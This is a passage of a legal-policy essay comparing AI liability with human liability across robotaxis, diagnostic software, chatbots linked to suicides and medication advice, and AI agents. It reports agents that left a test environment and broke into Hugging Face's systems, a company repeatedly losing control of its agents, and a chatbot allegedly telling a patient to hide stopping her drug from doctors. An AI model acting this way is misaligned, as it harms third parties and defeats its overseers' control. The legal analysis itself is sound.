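| Abraham and Rabin | Fund financed by manufacturers | Injury from the car's operation | About $1 million | About $1 million | Exceeds |
| Carmakers liable for all cars | Manufacturer | Probably only the car's involvement | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million | Exceeds, for people too |
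| Britain | The car's insurer | The car was driving itself and partly caused the crash | $700,000 | $700,000 | Exceeds |
| Germany | The keeper's insurer | Injury from the car's operation | $700,000, or less if she was grossly careless | The same | Matches |

Version B is the easier case because the car drove worse than a careful person would have. Every rule except Geistfeld's gives her some route to payment, but the rules differ in how hard her claim is to prove. To prove that the car reacted too slowly, she needs its log and an ordinary expert on stopping distances, while proving a defective design may take years. Most of the benefit of the computer driver rule therefore comes in crashes like this one, where American law already entitles her to payment.

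People can reasonably disagree about what the maker owes in Version A. The victim is better off than if an attentive person had been driving, and the manufacturer could fairly say that it has made her safer. But software that other companies already use would have avoided the injury, whereas a human driver could not have obtained better reflexes. That is a good reason to compare the car's software with other software in such cases. Abbott's later stage does this openly, and product liability can do it at greater expense. The fixed human standard in his first stage would give makers less reason to improve their cars once they reacted faster than people.

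Her carelessness costs her $300,000 under the rules that divide fault. Under Abraham and Rabin's fund, it costs her nothing unless she stepped directly into the car's path. At 70 feet, she was 1.6 seconds away, which is a long time for a computer, but an administrator used to human reflexes might well decide that she had stepped directly in front of the car.

The comparison in the first row also depends heavily on the country. In version B, an American manufacturer under the computer driver rule would pay more than 23 times what the motorist's insurer pays, although the law holds the manufacturer and the motorist to the same duty. If the motorist were German, his insurer would owe her the same $700,000 as the insurer of a driverless car.

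## The human comparison for chatbots, medical AI and software agents

The obvious human comparison for a robotaxi is a driver, but the right comparison for other kinds of AI is less clear. Software that reads medical scans does only part of a doctor's work. A chatbot can act as a friend, a tutor and a therapist in one conversation. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers is most like a criminal, but perhaps no one at the company that developed it wanted the break-in.

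### How few injured patients make a claim

Doctors owe their patients a clear duty of care and most are insured, yet very few patients injured by their negligence make a claim. The best-known evidence comes from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, based on the records of about 30,000 people treated in New York hospitals in 1984. Brennan, Leape and colleagues (1991), in *Incidence of Adverse Events and Negligence in Hospitalized Patients*, reported that treatment had injured 3.7 per cent of patients and attributed more than a quarter of the injuries to negligence. Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) then matched the records with the state's malpractice claims. Of 280 patients with negligent injuries, eight had filed a claim. Weighted to represent the whole state, that is about 1.5 per cent, with a margin of error from zero to 3.2 per cent.

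The statewide totals make claims look more common than that. Localio and colleagues estimated 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or about one claim for every eight injuries. But most claims in the sample came from patients in whom the reviewers found no negligent injury. According to The Doctors Company's *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, the reviewers found no medical injury in 26 of the 51 claims, and evidence of malpractice in only nine.

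The Doctors Company, which insures doctors, adds that negligence made no difference to how a claim ended. A later and much larger review by David Studdert, Michelle Mello and colleagues (2006) contradicts this. They examined 1,452 closed claims and found that insurers paid 73 per cent of those involving an injury caused by error, but 28 per cent of those without one. Courts and insurers distinguish valid claims from invalid ones fairly well, but most negligently injured patients never make a claim.

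More recent data give little reason to think this has changed. In a similar study of patients treated in Utah and Colorado in 1992, Studdert and colleagues found that 97 per cent of those with negligent injuries did not sue. Adam Schaffer and colleagues (2017) reported that paid claims per 1,000 doctors fell from about 20 a year in the mid-1990s to about nine in 2009–14. Injuries are still common: David Bates and colleagues (2023) found them in 23.6 per cent of admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018, and judged almost a quarter of them preventable. They defined injury more broadly than the Harvard researchers, so the two rates don't show that hospitals have become more dangerous. Nobody seems to have matched recent injuries with claims as the Harvard researchers did.

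Suppose software misses 1,000 cancers that a competent radiologist would have seen, and each miss costs the patient $400,000 on average, for a total loss of $400 million. If patients filed claims against the maker at the rate they did against doctors in New York, about 15 would file. Even if all of them won in full, the maker would pay about $6 million, or $6,000 for each missed cancer. The maker would then have no financial reason to add a check that cost $50,000 for every cancer it caught, although the check would save patients eight times its cost.

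This would matter a great deal in diagnosis. Leape (1991) found that negligence accounted for 75 per cent of injuries from diagnostic mistakes, compared with 17 per cent of injuries during surgery. A company that takes over diagnosis is therefore taking on the kind of work in which mistakes most often legally entitle patients to compensation.

Patients often fail to claim because they cannot tell bad care from the normal course of an illness, or because no lawyer will take a small case. Software largely removes the first obstacle, because a hospital could run its old scans through a corrected version and identify nearly everyone the earlier version had failed. If liability still matched the human record, the maker would pay 15 of every 1,000 such patients and nothing to the other 985, even though it could easily obtain their names. That would be even harder to defend than limiting a robotaxi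 company's liability to what a poor motorist can pay.

Courts can still judge the software by the care expected of a competent doctor, but they would have to decide separately who pays. As long as a doctor reviews the software's findings, the patient will usually claim against the doctor or hospital, much as a driver answers for a car with driver assistance. The treatment of human medical harms also varies by country. New Zealand pays for treatment injuries from a public fund without requiring proof of fault, so applying the same rules to AI as to doctors would be much more generous to patients there than in New York.

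### Which person should a chatbot be compared with?

In a wrongful-death suit, Bowen Wan's parents allege that ChatGPT made their daughter a 25-day plan for stopping her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors (*OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, International Business Times UK, 2026). A doctor who gave that advice would probably face a malpractice claim and action against his licence, while a friend would probably face neither. Whether a court compares ChatGPT to a doctor or a friend could therefore decide the case before anyone examines what the chatbot wrote.

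The suits over suicides raise the same difficulty. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted eight new complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs in a single week, with claims ranging well beyond suicide. As of December 1, 2026, families were still waiting to learn whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*. Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle several families' suits on undisclosed terms.

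American prosecutors rarely charge people for encouraging a suicide. In the best-known case, *Commonwealth v. Carter*, 17-year-old Michelle Carter urged her boyfriend by text and phone in 2014 to kill himself. When he lost his nerve, she told him to continue, and she called nobody for help. A Massachusetts judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter in 2017, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. She served less than a year in jail. In a similar Massachusetts case, Inyoung You pleaded guilty in 2021 and received a suspended sentence and probation. No national count of such prosecutions seems to exist, but these two drew attention largely because they were unusual.

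Part of the reason is free speech. In 2014 Minnesota's highest court struck down the parts of a state law that made it a crime to advise or encourage suicide, but kept the ban on assisting one. Courts have also traditionally treated a suicide as the person's own act, which makes it difficult to hold anyone else liable. Treating AI as the law treats friends and strangers would therefore leave chatbot companies close to immune.

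Therapists and hospitals are an exception. They have a duty to take reasonable care of patients they know to be at risk, and families sue them when they fail to do so. A chatbot company can object that it never agreed to treat anyone. But if it designs a product to remember people's troubles and respond warmly, it should expect some of them to rely on it as they would on a counsellor. A reasonable compromise would be to expect some care, though not a therapist's skill, once a user's messages show a clear danger.

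There is a case for caution in imposing liability. A rule that punished every conversation with a suicidal person could lead companies to make chatbots end such conversations, leaving people alone who may have nobody else to talk to. The number of deaths among users is also weak evidence of harm by itself. About 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If 100 million Americans used a chatbot that had no effect on the risk, about 14,000 would still die by suicide each year, many of them shortly after using it. A family has to show that the chatbot made a difference. The transcript helps because it preserves the whole exchange, which a jury seldom gets when the adviser was a person speaking face to face.

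The families' civil claims avoid much of the problem by focusing on the company's decisions instead of treating the chatbot as a person. They can argue that OpenAI designed the product badly, tested it too little or failed to act on warning signs. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a suit against Character.AI to proceed partly on that basis, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Design claims have no equivalent in cases against people, such as a suicidal teenager's friends, so the record of human cases offers little guidance on whether the families' claims should succeed.

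### Whose intent counts in a break-in?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents meant to stay inside a test environment broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that if a person had done the same thing, prosecutors could almost certainly have charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law on hacking. The law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts would make them read "like a criminal indictment".

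Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, but no court has found that software can know something in that sense, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not expect a charge under the current law. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports similar doubts from other experts.

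A federal appeals court has partly answered the question of whose intent matters, in a case about a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity that Amazon wanted to block. On the facts of the case, the court held that the user, not the AI tool, was accessing Amazon's site (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) adds that the hard part is working out which person is responsible. A customer had asked the shopping agent to buy something, whereas in the Hugging Face case OpenAI was both the developer and the user. The ruling would point to someone at OpenAI, but that person would still need to have intended the access.

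Robert Morris, whom Techdirt also mentions, is the closest human comparison. In 1988 he released a program that spread across the early internet and unintentionally disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction because the law required only that he intended the unauthorised access, not the damage. He received probation, community service and a fine of about $10,000. OpenAI's staff could say that they intended neither the access nor the damage, so a prosecutor who applied the same standard to the company might still fail to convict it.

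That defence gets weaker with each incident. The lawyer Elimu Kajunju told Johnson that only the first company could plausibly say it had not known its agents might do this. But knowing that a break-in is possible looks more like recklessness than like knowledge that a particular one is happening, and the current law does not clearly treat recklessness as enough for unauthorised access. The British law firm Mishcon de Reya identifies a similar gap in Britain's 1990 computer misuse law and asks whether recklessly or negligently releasing a system capable of such harm should be an offence.

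Replacing the agents with employees, as Ohm suggested, would not automatically make the company guilty either. Under federal law, a company is criminally liable for an employee's crime if the employee was acting within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. OpenAI could argue that an employee who broke into another firm during a test met neither condition. The comparison would help the victim more in a civil case, where a company can be liable for an employee's carelessness, such as a delivery driver running a red light.

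Human hackers also usually escape punishment. The think tank Third Way estimated in 2018 that police made an arrest for only about three in every 1,000 reported cyber incidents. The estimate is rough, but a low rate is plausible because most intruders are anonymous or abroad. OpenAI is easy to identify and reach, since it has an office in San Francisco and published its own account of what happened. If it were punished as rarely as hackers are arrested, it would benefit from the difficulty of finding other people.

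California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, on grounds that do not require proving that anyone intended the break-in. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in an environment it had not properly secured. He also alleges that the company learned of the break-in days later from Hugging Face, and that it has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

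OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also pointed to the technical and independent reports it has published and to stronger safeguards. Pointing to other companies with the same problem is a weak defence to a claim of inadequate precautions, because a whole industry can be careless. It may be a better argument for applying the same rules to all of them.

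The size of the penalty would depend on how a court counted violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of the 80 losses of control once, each defendant would owe $200,000. If it counted each Californian whom the company had misled about its safeguards, and found a million of them, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those orders would probably do more to prevent another break-in than fines of $200,000 per defendant.

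Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, and told Tucker that the owner is responsible for the missing lock. The common law is stricter, since a tiger's keeper is generally liable for the harm it does even if the lock was sound. California's suit is closer to Nelson's version because it depends on what OpenAI knew and failed to do.

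### Laws that ask what a person would owe

A bill introduced in Rhode Island in 2025 would write the human comparison into law. It would make a developer liable when its AI model injures someone who is not using it, if the same conduct by a person would be a tort (a wrong for which the victim can sue). The rule would not apply if the user intended the harm or could reasonably have foreseen it. The bill did not pass in 2025.

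Law professor Gabriel Weil has argued for this approach, starting from the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' negligence. When software does an employee's work and causes the same injury, the victim must usually show that the developer was careless. But nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI behave reliably, so a developer might take every reasonable precaution and still release a model that hurts people. The victim would then lose a claim only because a machine had replaced a worker. The bill would restore that claim, much as the computer driver proposal would for crashes.

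One weakness of the analogy is that an employer chooses and can supervise a worker's tasks, while the developer of a general-purpose model may know little about the thousands of businesses that use it. Those businesses are sometimes better placed to prevent an injury. Weil would answer that a developer can set terms for its customers and charge more for risky uses, while a stranger hurt by the model can do neither. That answer works better for a large company selling access to its own model than for one that has published a model for anyone to download.

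The Rhode Island rule gives sensible results for medical AI. A patient whose doctor relied on the software is not its user, and could recover if a competent doctor would have seen the cancer. Hugging Face was not a user either, and breaking into its computers would be a tort if a person did it. A court might have to infer the agents' purpose from what they did, as it does with a human intruder who refuses to testify. The rule would not help most families in the suicide cases, because the person who died was the user. Even if users could recover, a comparison with private individuals would bring in the protections that make *Carter* a rare conviction.

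California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, is much narrower. It bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that others were also at fault. In Rutherford (2026), the cybersecurity lawyer Ilia Kolochenko says existing law already makes whoever deployed an agent responsible for it. AB 316 only partly supports that view, because removing one defense does not prove that the company did anything wrong.

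Other proposals make little or no use of a human comparison. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers over defective designs and missing warnings. It would suit the chatbot cases best, because users could sue too. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have also introduced a bill that would make AI companies criminally and civilly liable for hacking by agents. A developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that its agent could hack, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Prosecutors must prove much more than "should have known" against a human hacker, so the bill is stricter than the human standard.

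Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) reported that Ohm instead urged Congress at the Senate hearing to adopt strict liability for developers. The SAFE AI Act comes close to strict liability. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes it as a discussion draft that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. A company can escape liability under hacking law because no person intended the break-in, but under this draft the lack of intent would be part of what made the company liable.

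The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly covers software, including AI, and holds the maker liable if a product is less safe than people are entitled to expect. An injured person does not have to prove carelessness, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes one too hard to prove. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, which could help chatbot users. However, companies may argue that a chatbot's answers are information, which the directive does not treat as a product.

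Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a European company in Hugging Face's position would have to rely on national law, which often requires proof of fault. A separate proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such claims easier, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss renewed calls to fill the gap.

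| Measure | When the developer is liable | Compared with a person? | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhode Island bill | Its model injures a non-user by conduct that would be a tort in a person | Yes | Did not pass in 2025 |
| California AB 316 | Existing law decides, but "the AI did it" is no defence | No | In force |
| AI LEAD Act | Defective design or missing warnings | No | Introduced, not passed |
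| Hawley–Murphy bill | Its agent hacks, and it lacked safeguards and should have known the risk | Partly, since it extends a law written for people | Introduced, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Its model takes an unintended action against a third party | No | Discussion draft |
| EU product liability directive | A defect injures an individual | No | Applies from December 9 |

The two Senate bills will lapse if the current Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in January 2027, though their sponsors' successors or allies can reintroduce them.

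### Harms that no person could cause

The human comparison can work even at large scale. If software makes a doctor's mistake 1,000 times, a court can work out what one doctor would owe and multiply by 1,000. The comparison fails when an act is harmless if one person does it but harmful in bulk. One person reading a public website does no damage, but thousands of agents reading it at once can make it unusable for everyone else. A court that considered only whether any single visit would be a tort could find nothing wrong.

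Scale also creates duties that an individual would not have. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. A therapist can fairly say that he misjudged one patient, but a company can measure how often its chatbot responds badly and compare versions. A small change in that rate could matter more than how the chatbot handles any one conversation, and probably only the company or a regulator would see it.

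Some possible harms would also be too large for any company to pay for. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI developer worth $100 billion runs a one-in-10,000 risk each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so it expects to pay only $10 million. Weil has proposed making up the difference with punitive damages in smaller cases that reveal the same danger. If three such cases arose each year, the company would pay an extra $30 million in each. This resembles the damages multiplier, but it corrects for harm that would bankrupt the company rather than for injurers who are never caught.

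The proposal depends on knowing the probability of a disaster that has never happened. Courts can estimate how often radiologists miss cancers, but they have no record from which to estimate a one-in-10,000 chance of such a disaster, and a tenfold error in either direction would change the award tenfold. The US Supreme Court has also indicated that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. If a victim like Hugging Face had lost $1 million, an extra $30 million would be far above that limit. Testing and licensing rules would face the same uncertainty about the risk, but they could apply before the disaster, while the company still existed.
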